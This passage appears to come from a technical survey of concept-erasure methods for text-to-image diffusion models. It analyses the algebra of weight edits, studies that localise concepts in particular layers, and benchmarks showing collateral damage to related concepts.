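The $N$ terms with $i = j$ are never negative, so they can't cancel. The roughly $N^2$ cross terms cancel only if the overlaps have mixed signs. The change itself therefore grows somewhere between $\sqrt{N}$ and $N$. Prompts that overlap with "person" are especially vulnerable because every edit can affect them through the shared replacement.

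In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase up to 1,000 artists in one calculation. After 100 erasures, images generated from everyday captions still matched them nearly as well as before (a CLIP score of 30.1, down from 31.3), but after 500 the score fell to 21.1. The average visual difference from the original model's images rose from 0.05 after one erasure to 0.30 after 100. That sixfold rise is closer to the tenfold rise expected from square-root growth than to the hundredfold rise expected from proportional growth, though this measure levels off when images change a lot.

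The test does not isolate the effect of the number of erasures, because the researchers preserved whichever of the 1,000 artists they did not erase. The run with 100 erasures preserved 900 artists, and the run with 1,000 preserved none. Testing on everyday captions also reveals little about the effect on closely related concepts. For artists who were neither erased nor preserved, quality began to decline after about 100 erasures.

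More recent methods still typically erase about 100 concepts. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed 100 celebrities at once in five seconds. Wu and colleagues made 100 edits one after another, as a company might when removal requests arrive over time. In images of celebrities who were not meant to be erased, a vision-language model could name the person 70.6% of the time before the edits, 0% after 100 UCE edits and 54.4% after 100 SPEED edits. Some prompts for erased celebrities also began to produce noise instead of a generic person, because later edits had changed the weights that earlier edits relied on.

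The researchers' own method, CEASE, kept the figure at 65.9%. It prevents every edit from changing the output for the shared replacement. When earlier edits strongly affect the current target, it also removes the earlier edits' main output directions from the new edit. The researchers did not test longer sequences because each additional edit requires generating and scoring thousands of images.

### What protection costs

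To protect a neighbouring concept, an edit must change the target's output without changing the neighbour's. If the neighbour's output must not change at all, the edit can use only the part of the horse vector that is perpendicular to the neighbour's vector. For unit vectors, the squared length of this part is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so it shrinks as the two vectors get closer.

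The table shows this for one target and one protected concept, with text vectors of length 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$. In each cell, the first number is how far the target moves towards its replacement and the second is how far the protected concept moves, both as a share of the full displacement from the target to its replacement.

| Cosine with the target | No protection | On the preservation list | Exact protection |
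|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 91%, 86% | 64%, 31% | 49%, 0% |
| 0.80 | 91%, 73% | 81%, 14% | 78%, 0% |
| 0.036 | 91%, 3.3% | 91%, 0.3% | 91%, 0% |

Protecting an unrelated concept has almost no effect on the erasure. Protecting a neighbour whose cosine with the erased concept is 0.80 weakens the erasure only a little. At 0.95, which might be the cosine of "mare" with "horse", exact protection stops the erasure halfway.

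The editor could lower $\lambda$ to complete the erasure, but the matrix must then change more, and the extra change affects concepts that are not on the list. Suppose the edit protects "donkey" exactly and moves "horse" all the way. If "zebra" is unlisted and has a cosine of 0.8 with both animals, its share falls from 80% to 44%, because part of what it has in common with "horse" also belongs to "donkey". The typical share for an unrelated concept rises instead. At a width of 768, it goes from 3.6% to 6.0%, and it would reach 12% if the protected neighbour had a cosine of 0.95 with the target. At a width of 2,048, the corresponding shares are 2.2%, 3.7% and 7.1%. Protecting a close neighbour therefore disturbs unrelated concepts less in a wider text space, although the extra width does not reduce the neighbour's own overlap with the target.

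A preservation list must also be long enough to protect concepts that are not on it. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, they had to preserve about 500 others before artists on neither list stayed almost unchanged.

Fine-tuning methods can apply the same idea as a penalty. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes two methods that build on ESD, AdvUn and Receler, which penalise any difference between the edited and original models on a set of retained concepts. In *HOSE*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in setting the penalty's weight, since too small a weight lets the edit damage other content and too large a weight leaves the erasure incomplete.

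Wei and colleagues, like SPEED, try to avoid this choice by projecting the edit, which removes every component that would affect a retained concept. The remaining directions form the null space of the retained vectors. Its dimension is the width of the text space minus the number of independent directions those vectors span. Retaining 500 independent concepts leaves 268 dimensions in a text space of width 768 and 1,548 in one of width 2,048. Retaining 768 independent concepts leaves no room for any edit in the narrower space.

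Li and colleagues found that long lists of retained concepts cause trouble well before that point. To leave enough room for the erasure, the calculation must treat directions that the retained concepts use only slightly as if they were free, which damages those concepts. They therefore keep on the list only the concepts that an unprotected edit would move more than average. For a single target and retained vectors of equal length, these are the ones with the largest squared cosines with the target. The researchers then add variations of each remaining concept to cover more prompts, and hold constant the output for the marker that opens every prompt, since changing it could affect every image.

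Some trade-off remains between erasing one concept and preserving others. Wei and colleagues set a threshold below which a direction counts as free to change, and they use different thresholds for different layers of the U-Net. A higher threshold lets the erasure change more directions but also alters more of what the retained concepts use. They acknowledge that their method still reduces image quality somewhat.

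Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, make the compromise adjustable. Their method, CARE, leaves the weights alone and edits the value vectors while the model generates an image. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes the target's whole direction $t$ from these vectors. CARE instead removes the direction

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M} B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

where the rows of $B$ are the value vectors of $M$ retained concepts. When $\gamma$ is very large, $d$ points the same way as $t$, and CARE does what AdaVD does. As $\gamma$ shrinks, $d$ loses the parts of $t$ that the retained concepts also use.

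Leaving the shared parts out of an edit sometimes protects other concepts without weakening the erasure. When the researchers erased only Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE removed him more thoroughly than AdaVD and changed Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob less. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE again changed SpongeBob less, but it removed Mickey less thoroughly. Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.6 in the original model to 19.9 with AdaVD, but only to 22.6 with CARE. Sparing what Mickey shares with other cartoon characters may have left too little of him to remove, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

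### Changing fewer weights

An editor can also try to spare other concepts by concentrating the edit in fewer weights. The one-word edit, $(v^* - Wc)\,c^\top$, instead generally makes a small change to every entry of the matrix. Novello and Tonello argue that this becomes a problem in larger models. The key and value matrices have 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4, and 340 million in SDXL. They report that closed-form edits erase concepts less effectively on SDXL, and suggest that the larger model spreads a concept's information across more weights.

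When UCE was used to erase Van Gogh's style from SDXL, a classifier still recognised it in 86% of the images. Picasso's style stayed at 98%, but the edit looks clean only because it removed so little of Van Gogh's style. The algebra does not predict such a weak erasure, since the target reaches its new output at any width when $\lambda$ is small. SDXL also differs from smaller models in its text encoders and layout, so the number of weights may not be the cause.

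Novello and Tonello's alternative, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight in the edited matrices. The penalty sets 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights to zero, so the method alters most of the matrix to concentrate the concepts in the remaining weights. Recognition of Van Gogh fell to 72% and recognition of Picasso fell further, to 58%, while Hokusai stayed at 100%. Some painters evidently depended more than others on the weights that SPACE changed, but we can't tell from these scores which weights they depended on.

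## Where in the model is a concept stored, and does that change with size?

If a larger model kept each concept in its own small group of weights, an editor could change that group and leave the rest of the model alone. Localisation means finding the layers, neurons or directions that a concept depends on. The results depend on the search method as well as the model.

### Corrupting the prompt and restoring one layer

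*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts causal tracing, a technique from language model research, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The technique compares three runs of the same model. In the first, the model draws, say, a house in the style of Van Gogh. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears. In the third, they keep the noise but copy one layer's activations from the first run at every denoising step. If the style returns, they count that layer as causal. They judged whether the style had returned by the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a caption, and set the threshold using people's ratings of a small sample.

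The researchers traced objects, styles, colours and actions. They found causal layers in many parts of the U-Net, with more in the half that builds the image up than in the half that shrinks it. The first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, colour or action, while the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network could restore only an action. The other cross-attention layers mattered little, and many of the causal layers do not read the prompt directly.

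The result was much simpler in the text encoder, where only one of the 24 layers, the first self-attention layer, could restore the concept. It did so at the last token of the concept's name for all four kinds of concept.

The same layer also restores bicycles and the colour red, so it is a poor candidate for where the model keeps Van Gogh separate from everything else. Causal tracing shows that a layer's activations carry enough information to produce a concept, but not that its weights store the concept. In one experiment, researchers restored the activations of an early U-Net layer and replaced the whole caption with noise in every later cross-attention layer. The requested objects still appeared, because the copied activations already included whatever the earlier layers had contributed and the later layers no longer needed the prompt.

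Even so, the single site in the encoder gave the researchers a convenient place to edit. Their method, DIFF-QUICKFIX, changes only the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that produces this layer's output. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \| W_{\text{out}} k_i - v_i \|^2 + \lambda \| W_{\text{out}} - W'_{\text{out}} \|^2$$

where $W'_{\text{out}}$ is the original matrix, $k_i$ is the input that the matrix receives for the last token of the target's name, and $v_i$ is the original output for a replacement such as "painting".

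This is the UCE calculation without a preservation list, applied to the encoder instead of the denoiser. The cosine rule therefore holds here too, but it uses the angle between vectors at this early stage of the encoder, which may differ from the angle between the final text vectors.

The edit takes less than a second. The same edit in any of the encoder's other self-attention layers did not remove the target. Removing 50 artists' styles at once lowered the average CLIP score between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

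They also took a list of ten concepts, including Van Gogh, Monet, Snoopy and "cat", erased one at a time, and tested the other nine, whose CLIP scores hardly changed. Some of the concepts are closely related, such as Van Gogh and Monet. But a score pooled over nine concepts can hide damage to one of them, and a generic landscape with visible brushstrokes may still match "Monet" fairly well.

The edit mostly cut the link between a concept and its name, while the concept itself remained in the denoiser. After the researchers replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. The prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced a Van Gogh after they erased his name.

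### Giving a few layers a different prompt

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, much of the same team (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing on newer models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 again had one causal site in its text encoder, but SDXL and DeepFloyd, which uses T5, had none. They concluded that the single site appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. SDXL is larger than Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it also combines two encoders, which could explain the difference without any effect of size.

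In SDXL's U-Net, only about 5% of the layers were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong causal layers. The SDXL figure might mean that the larger model concentrates its concepts. It might also mean that each layer contributes less because SDXL has many more of them, so fewer may be able to restore a concept alone. A test that restores one layer at a time would miss a concept that needs ten layers working together.

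LocoGen therefore tests several layers together and does not add noise. Most cross-attention layers receive the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent layers receive a prompt without the style. If the style disappears from the image, those few layers control it. LocoGen tries every run of $m$ adjacent layers and selects the one that weakens the concept most. The goal is to find the smallest $m$ that weakens it enough.

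| Model | Cross-attention layers | Layers controlling style | Layers controlling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2, starting at layer 8 | 2, starting at layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 3, starting at layer 8 | 3, starting at layer 8 |
| SDXL | 70 | 3, starting at layer 45 | 5, starting at layer 15 |

By this count, style depends on 13% of the layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4% in SDXL. The key and value matrices in these layers have about 3.9 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 15.7 million in SDXL. They make up a smaller share of all key and value weights in SDXL (5% instead of 21%), but editing only these layers still means changing four times as many weights.

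The search method also limits the comparison. The researchers first found the best $m$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5, then searched around the same percentage of layers in the other models. They considered only adjacent layers, so they could not have found a concept that depended on five layers scattered across SDXL.

In DeepFloyd, the layers that controlled style depended on the prompt, starting at layer 12 for Van Gogh and layer 16 for Monet. In each of the other models, one group of layers controlled every style that the researchers tried.

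Five people checked LocoGen's results by comparing 132 pairs of images from four models, made with and without the changed prompt. In 92.6% of cases, they gave a rating above the lowest on a five-point scale, meaning they saw at least some of the intended change. Ratings of four or five made up 37.5% of the ratings for style, 62% for objects and 87% for facts, such as who the British monarch is. Across all three kinds, 58% of ratings were that high for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 43% for version 2.1 and 50% for SDXL, so SDXL's layers were neither the easiest nor the hardest to identify.

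Basu and colleagues then edited the layers that LocoGen had found. Their method, LocoEdit, uses the same kind of formula as DIFF-QUICKFIX but applies it to the key and value matrices of those layers. It weakened styles most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, a model derived from the Stable Diffusion 1 family, and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. Its edits to facts worked about equally well in all four models.

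LocoEdit produced incoherent images on DeepFloyd, and the researchers suspect the text encoder is the cause. In CLIP, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last token of a name gathers information from the whole name. In T5, tokens also draw on those after them, so information about "Van Gogh" reaches other tokens too, and an edit that changes the output for one token misses part of the concept. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use T5 alongside CLIP, so they may be difficult to edit for the same reason, which is unrelated to their parameter counts.

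To check for side effects, the researchers used 320 everyday prompts, such as a common object on a beach or in a forest. The average CLIP score fell from 30.04 to 29.99 after a style edit and to 29.40 after an object edit. They did not test closely related concepts, so the result can't show whether removing Van Gogh's style also damages Monet's.

They also looked for styles in individual neurons of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Within the controlling layers, they ranked neurons by how much their responses differed between prompts with and without an artist's name, then switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 out of 1,280. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also made the images worse. The researchers suggest that the same neurons contribute to other visual attributes, as polysemantic neurons would, but switching off 8% of a layer could also damage images more generally. Testing which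 other concepts got worse would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Localisation in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, searched three models that have replaced the U-Net with a transformer: PixArt-α, with 28 blocks, SANA, with 10, and FLUX, with 57. Instead of trying out groups of layers, they measured how much each word adds to the image at each block. The contribution of token $j$ to image patch $i$ is

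$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{i,j}^{h}\, v_j^{h}\, W_o^{h} \Big\|$$

where $a_{i,j}^h$ is the attention that the patch pays to the token in attention head $h$, $v_j^h$ is the token's value vector, and $W_o^h$ is the head's output matrix. Averaging over patches, prompts and random seeds gives one score per block.

To check the scores, the researchers withheld the concept from the top $K$ blocks. When the prompt was "the Batman walking through a desert", these blocks received "a character walking through a desert", and the other blocks received the original prompt. FLUX updates its text vectors from block to block, so the researchers ran it once with each prompt, then copied the text vectors from the "character" run into the top $K$ blocks of the "Batman" run.

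The experiments covered 1,108 artists' styles and smaller sets of celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals, and violent or sexual content. The important blocks formed a narrow group in SANA but were more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, withholding the name from two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but animals were much harder to remove than characters, landmarks or celebrities. Finding where FLUX stores a character such as Batman may therefore reveal little about where it stores an animal such as a horse.

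The number of blocks involved also varied among concepts of the same kind. In PixArt-α, withholding an artist's name from four blocks was enough to remove about 80% of the styles. Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about 12. When the researchers asked the language model GPT-4o to compare the groups of artists, it described the styles that needed fewer blocks as simpler and more abstract. This is only suggestive, since GPT-4o was given artists' names rather than independent ratings of their work.

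This test measures how many blocks can supply a concept's name, which may differ from how many store the concept. If the model can draw a black panther when only a few blocks receive the name, an experimenter must withhold the name from nearly all the blocks to make the panther disappear. The concept would then appear widely distributed even if the weights that draw the panther were close together.

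The researchers also tested whether localisation reduces side effects. They erased 30 artists' styles from PixArt-α by retraining either all 28 blocks or only the five with the highest scores for the target style. Retraining only five erased the styles about as well, preserved similar concepts better and reduced general image quality less. It was also 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

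A second experiment trained PixArt-α to draw one particular dog, changing either nine selected blocks or all of them. With nine, the model kept more of the distinctive appearance of other dogs, such as huskies and golden retrievers. These dogs are similar to the one being taught, so the result is more relevant to entanglement than a test on everyday captions. However, the experiment compared the selected blocks with the whole model, not with an equal number of other blocks. Changing any nine blocks might have preserved the other dogs just as well.

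### From layers to features

A block can process many concepts at once, so Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, searched for smaller units within blocks. They studied SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites a block's output $h$ as a sum of a few feature directions $f_\rho$ chosen from a long list:

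$$h \approx \sum_{\rho=1}^{n_f} s_\rho f_\rho$$

Most of the strengths $s_\rho$ are zero. The best version had 5,120 features, of which at most 160 were active at any position in the image. The autoencoder learns the features without labels, from the block's outputs for 1.5 million captions. Researchers then work out what each feature does by looking at the images where it is strongest and by adding it to new images or subtracting it from them.

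SDXL Turbo has 11 transformer blocks, and Surkov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the four that affected images most. One block mainly influenced composition, another added local detail, and a third controlled colour, texture and style. The role of the fourth was unclear. The features the autoencoders learned also worked in ordinary SDXL without retraining.

These results partly agree with LocoGen's. If we number SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers from input to output, layer 45, where LocoGen located style, is the first layer of the style block, and layer 15, where it located objects, is the first layer of the composition block. But when Surkov and colleagues transferred features between pairs of images, object changes relied mostly on the detail block. The images in each pair started from the same noise and had nearly identical prompts, so the composition may already have been in place.

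In these transfers, the researchers took features from an image of a pig, for instance, and inserted them while the model was drawing a bunny. They measured how closely the result matched the new description and how much it differed from the original image. Sparse features balanced the two better than individual neurons for eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, which often moved elsewhere in the image instead. This is discouraging for concept erasure, though removing one object from one image is a different task from preventing a model from ever drawing it.

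The test measured damage within a single image and did not examine neighbouring concepts. It also can't show that the features are fully separate. The 5,120 feature directions lie in a space of 1,280 dimensions, so the root-mean-square cosine between them is at least 0.024 (the Welch bound), and subtracting one feature will usually change the readout of others slightly. Because the researchers choose how many features the autoencoder has, finding more features in a larger model would not by itself prove that the model separates concepts better.

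SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) erases concepts using sparse autoencoders. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, the method attaches an autoencoder in the middle of a U-Net and suppresses the target concept's features while the model generates an image. The model's weights stay the same, so anyone who has the files can detach the autoencoder and bring the concept back.

The main difficulty is choosing which features to switch off. Surkov and colleagues rank features with a score that they describe as similar to SAeUron's:

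$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{target}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{target}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{other}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{other}}}$$

The first term is the feature's share of all activity in images of the target, and the second is its share in the comparison images. A high score means the feature is much more prominent in the target images.

Suppose images of horses activate features for fur, hooves and a horse's head, with shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Images of donkeys activate the same fur and hooves features with the same shares, but a donkey's head instead of a horse's. If the editor compares horses with donkeys, fur and hooves score 0 and only the horse's head scores 0.3, so switching off that feature would leave donkeys intact. If the editor compares horses with cars, fur scores highest, and switching it off would damage images of every furry animal. The choice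 of comparison images can therefore change how an edit affects related concepts, even when the model and its features stay the same.

### Located but not separate

A few layers may control a concept because every concept of that kind passes through them. The connecting layer that Kumar and colleagues edit is an extreme case, since all the text information must pass through it. Blocking the whole layer would remove horses, donkeys and everything else a prompt can name. They therefore train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to separate concepts within the layer.

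In LocoGen's results for SDXL, layers 45 to 47 control both Van Gogh's style and Monet's. By the cosine rule, a closed-form edit to "Van Gogh" restricted to these layers would still affect "Monet". The restriction leaves the object layers near layer 15 unchanged, so it should protect objects better than it protects other styles.

Kumar and colleagues' comparison of LocoEdit and UCE is a rough test of this prediction. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, they had to replace the original search with zero-ablation, which sets a component's output to zero to see what the model loses. The table shows the results after style removal for the two models in which LocoEdit and UCE erased the target about equally well.

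| Model | Method | Target removed | Other styles recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | LocoEdit | 66% | 33% | 83% |
| FLUX | UCE | 67% | 35% | 77% |
| Infinity-8B | LocoEdit | 80% | 60% | 63% |
| Infinity-8B | UCE | 77% | 59% | 69% |

The FLUX results fit the prediction, since the localised edit preserved more objects but no more of the other styles. On Infinity-8B, the localised edit preserved fewer objects, so restricting the edit does not reliably help even with unrelated concepts. The two methods differ in other ways, such as how they limit changes to the weights.

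Van Gogh and Monet depended on different layers in DeepFloyd, which makes it look more promising for separate edits. But LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, so locating two concepts in different places does not guarantee that an available method can edit either of them there.

Testing directly whether a model stores concepts separately would require two closely related ones, such as horses and donkeys. If disabling one group of weights removed horses but left donkeys, and disabling another did the reverse, the model would have at least some separate weights for each animal. Locating the weights for each animal on its own can't establish this, because both searches could lead to the same weights.

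### Larger models mostly store concepts differently

The evidence does not show a consistent change with size. SDXL controls style through a smaller share of its layers than Stable Diffusion 1.5 does, but that could be because SDXL has more layers. If applying a style takes about three layers in a model of any size, those layers make up 19% of a 16-layer model and 4% of a 70-layer one. We could not infer from the smaller share how many styles use the same three layers.

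Among the three transformers that Zarei and colleagues studied, larger models don't consistently store concepts in fewer blocks either. FLUX, by far the largest, concentrates copyrighted characters in very few blocks but spreads animals widely. The much smaller SANA also concentrates its concepts. Differences between kinds of concept within one model can matter as much as differences between models.

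Larger models seem to arrange concepts differently, and finding a concept in them often requires a different search method. However, the models in these studies differ in more than size, so none of these differences can be attributed to parameter count alone.

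## What else changes when one concept is erased?

Researchers can measure side effects from a model's images alone, however its weights are arranged. They erase a concept, prompt the edited model for many other concepts, and compare its images with the original model's. Three recent benchmarks, all using Stable Diffusion 1.4, do this on a larger scale than the horse experiment.

### Lookalikes, rival painters and familiar pairs

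In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a set of over 100 concepts grouped around targets. They asked a language model for each target's neighbours and, separately, for other names for the target. They then dropped concepts that existing models struggled to draw. For "horse", the neighbours are mule, donkey, llama and tapir, while thoroughbred, Arabian horse and mustang count as versions of the target. The horse experiment had averaged the two groups together.

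EraseBench includes four kinds of neighbours for its target concepts: concepts that look like the target (tiger for "cat"), artists with a similar style (Pissarro for Monet), members of the same category (guppy for "goldfish"), and concepts that form a familiar pair with the target (key for "lock").

The researchers erased each target with ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn. MACE calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula, as UCE does, and also trains a small add-on for each target. Receler inserts small "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers. AdvUnlearn has the same goal as ESD, and both it and Receler train against prompts designed to bring the target back. The language model Gemini Flash wrote more than ten prompts for each concept. The researchers generated ten images per prompt and classified them with CLIP.

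The table shows the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the requested concept.

| Method | Target objects | Their lookalikes | Target artists | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
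| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

Recognition of neighbouring concepts in the same category fell from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler. Receler reduced recognition of similar artists even more, by two thirds.

UCE did the least damage to other concepts, but it was also the weakest at erasing objects. The comparison is fairer for artists, where UCE and MACE removed the named painter about equally well and UCE still preserved more of the similar painters. However, MACE was better at removing a style when the prompt described it without naming the painter, so its erasure may have been stronger overall. Weaker erasure did not always protect similar concepts. ESD left three times as many target objects recognisable as Receler did, but the two methods damaged similar objects about equally.

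After UCE erased "goat", recognition of sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while recognition of ibex, a wild goat, fell only from 46% to 40%. AdvUnlearn had the opposite effect, leaving sheep at 95% and cutting ibex to 14%. Both methods erased the same concept from the same model, so the way the model stores goats can't by itself determine which related concepts become harder to recognise.

An edit can also leave a concept recognisable but make it look worse. Amara and colleagues scored images with a model trained on people's ratings to detect visible flaws, such as misplaced body parts. Neighbours of "cat" scored 88 before the edit and 72 to 75 after it, where a higher score means fewer flaws. UCE scored lowest, although CLIP still recognised most of the neighbours after its edit.

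Human judges also saw a drop in quality. Eleven people each compared 50 pairs of images of non-target concepts, with one image from the original model and one from the model edited with UCE. They mostly preferred the original image for overall quality and found it less distorted. They also thought it matched the label better, but by a smaller margin and with many neutral answers. Nine other people compared the original model with AdvUnlearn's version and also preferred the original.

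The researchers tried to protect neighbouring concepts by adding them to the list of concepts to preserve. When they erased "cat", adding tiger and panther to the list partly restored those animals, though distortions remained. As the list grew, cats began to reappear. Adding house, elephant and boat instead did not help the big cats. Both results are consistent with the algebra of preservation lists.

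### Red buses, red cars and wooden birds

EraseBench mostly tests single concepts, while users often ask for an object with particular attributes. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces Side Effect Evaluation (SEE), which covers 79 everyday objects in 11 superclasses, such as vehicles, animals and furniture. Each prompt names an object and may add one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. Since any attribute can be left out, each object has $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056.

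The researchers edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn, RECE (another closed-form method) and SPM (which trains a small adapter). For each prompt, they generated four images from the original model and four from each edited model, starting from the same noise. They used CLIP and three vision-language models to check what the images showed.

The edits damaged concepts close to the target. Erasing "red car" made the models worse at generating red buses, and after "blue couch" was erased, no edited model could produce a blue chair. In another test, erasing "cup" with four of the methods reduced the share of correct wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%. The damage was generally greater for prompts whose text vectors were closer to the target's, and for prompts that differed from the target by fewer attributes.

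The edits also damaged more distant concepts. Accuracy on everything they should have preserved fell from 92% to between 53% (SPM) and 67% (UCE). No superclass contains more than ten of the 79 objects, so even destroying the target's entire superclass would lower the average by only about 12 points. The actual drop was at least 25 points, so much of the damage must have been to objects in other superclasses.

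This seems to contradict EraseBench, where CLIP still recognised every house and hot air balloon after each of the five methods had erased "cat", "goat" or "seal". But that test used only two unrelated concepts, both so easy that the original model never failed on them. SEE's unusual combinations may be more fragile, so a model that can still draw a house might be unable to draw a small green rubber one.

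The edits also missed many versions of the target. Models that no longer drew a bird for "a bird" still drew one for "a red bird", and the same happened with cars. Across all prompts for the target, with and without attributes, CLIP still detected it in 23% to 34% of images, and prompts further from the target's plain name were more likely to produce it. Erasing a superclass often had almost no effect on prompts for its members. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular vehicles still produced them 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. The edits worked somewhat better on kitchenware, where the figure fell from 95% to between 59% and 66%.

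These failures complicate the idea that damage spreads through shared features. A car has whatever features all vehicles share, so an edit that removed those features should also remove cars. The edits seem instead to have acted mainly on the word "vehicle". "Red car" and "red bus" share the word "red", so an edit that changes the model's response to that word could account for some of the harm to buses.

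SEE also found that erasing an object can move its attributes to the wrong object. For example, the researchers erased "bench", then asked for a wooden bench and a bird. The bench disappeared, but the bird came out wooden. CLIP detected the attribute on the second object 35% of the time in the original model's images and 52% to 61% of the time after the edits. Maps of the model's attention showed that the patches responding to "wooden" had shifted from the bench to the bird.

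An unedited model might also draw a wooden bird if the prompt left out the bench, because "wooden" would have only the bird to describe, so this may not be damage from the edit. Saha and colleagues compared the edited models only with an original model that could draw both objects, so they can't separate this effect from a change in how the model attaches attributes to objects. Size attributes are also hard to judge. Before any erasure, CLIP already found the first object's size on the second object in 55% of the original model's images, perhaps because it's not obvious when a donut counts as "large".

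### Counting and colours after removing nudity

Some methods that remove nudity from a model also make it worse at drawing unrelated things together, such as a green banana and a brown dog. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 16 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for this kind of damage. They used two existing benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, to check whether models could draw the right number of objects, place them correctly and give each one the right colour. They excluded any prompt that named the erased concept.

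The table gives results for some of the 12 methods tested on GenEval. All figures are percentages, and the second column is the share of 200 prompts likely to produce nudity that no longer produced it.

| Method | Nudity removed | One object | Two objects | Colour | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92.5 | 35.1 | 70.7 | 28.1 |
| SPM | 59.0 | 94.7 | 32.3 | 70.2 | 30.9 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 93.8 | 34.3 | 73.1 | 29.1 |
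| UCE | 93.5 | 92.8 | 26.8 | 69.4 | 28.8 |
| ESD | 93.0 | 90.3 | 24.0 | 66.5 | 20.9 |
| MACE | 89.5 | 89.7 | 24.2 | 54.8 | 23.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100 | 93.1 | 19.9 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

AdvUnlearn's model drew single objects as well as the original did but failed far more often on prompts for two objects. ESD's model lost about a quarter of its already poor ability to count. EraseDiff removed all nudity by destroying nearly everything else. The researchers describe its images as generic figures placed in the centre, whatever the prompt.

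Spatial relations are harder to assess because the original model rarely got them right. It placed objects correctly in only 3.3% of GenEval's images, and UCE reduced this to 2.0%, a relative loss of 38.5%. Every method's relative loss is a multiple of one thirteenth, so the original model probably succeeded in just 13 images and UCE's in eight. T2I-CompBench++ gives stronger evidence. Its score for arranging objects in a flat scene fell with every method except SPM, by 22% with UCE, 26% with ESD and 56% with AdvUnlearn.

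Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that effective erasure tends to weaken these skills. ACE is an exception, removing nearly all nudity without lowering the average score on either benchmark. However, it lost 31% on flat arrangement and 15% on prompts very close to the target, which the researchers made by changing phrases such as "a naked man" to "a man". On those prompts, AdvUnlearn lost 65% and UCE only 2%.

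### Why the usual checks looked fine

Before these benchmarks, researchers often checked for side effects with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real photographs. A lower value means a closer match. FID does not check whether an image fits its prompt. If a prompt asks for a banana and a dog and the model draws only a realistic dog, the image can still look like a normal photograph.

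FID can reveal that a model has collapsed, but it may not reveal that a model leaves out half of what the prompt describes. AdvUnlearn's FID was 18.5, close to the original model's 17.9, but its average score on T2I-CompBench++ fell by 37%. EAP's FID of 17.5 was slightly better than the original's, yet its score on the same benchmark fell by 7%. EraseDiff did collapse, and its FID was 73.1.

The CLIP score does compare each image with its prompt, but averaging it over general captions dilutes any local damage. If ten captions out of 1,000 mention a neighbour of the target, and an edit lowers the scores of those ten by 40%, the average falls by only 0.4%. Basu and colleagues measured a tiny drop after LocoEdit removed a style, which could also hide serious damage to the styles of similar painters.

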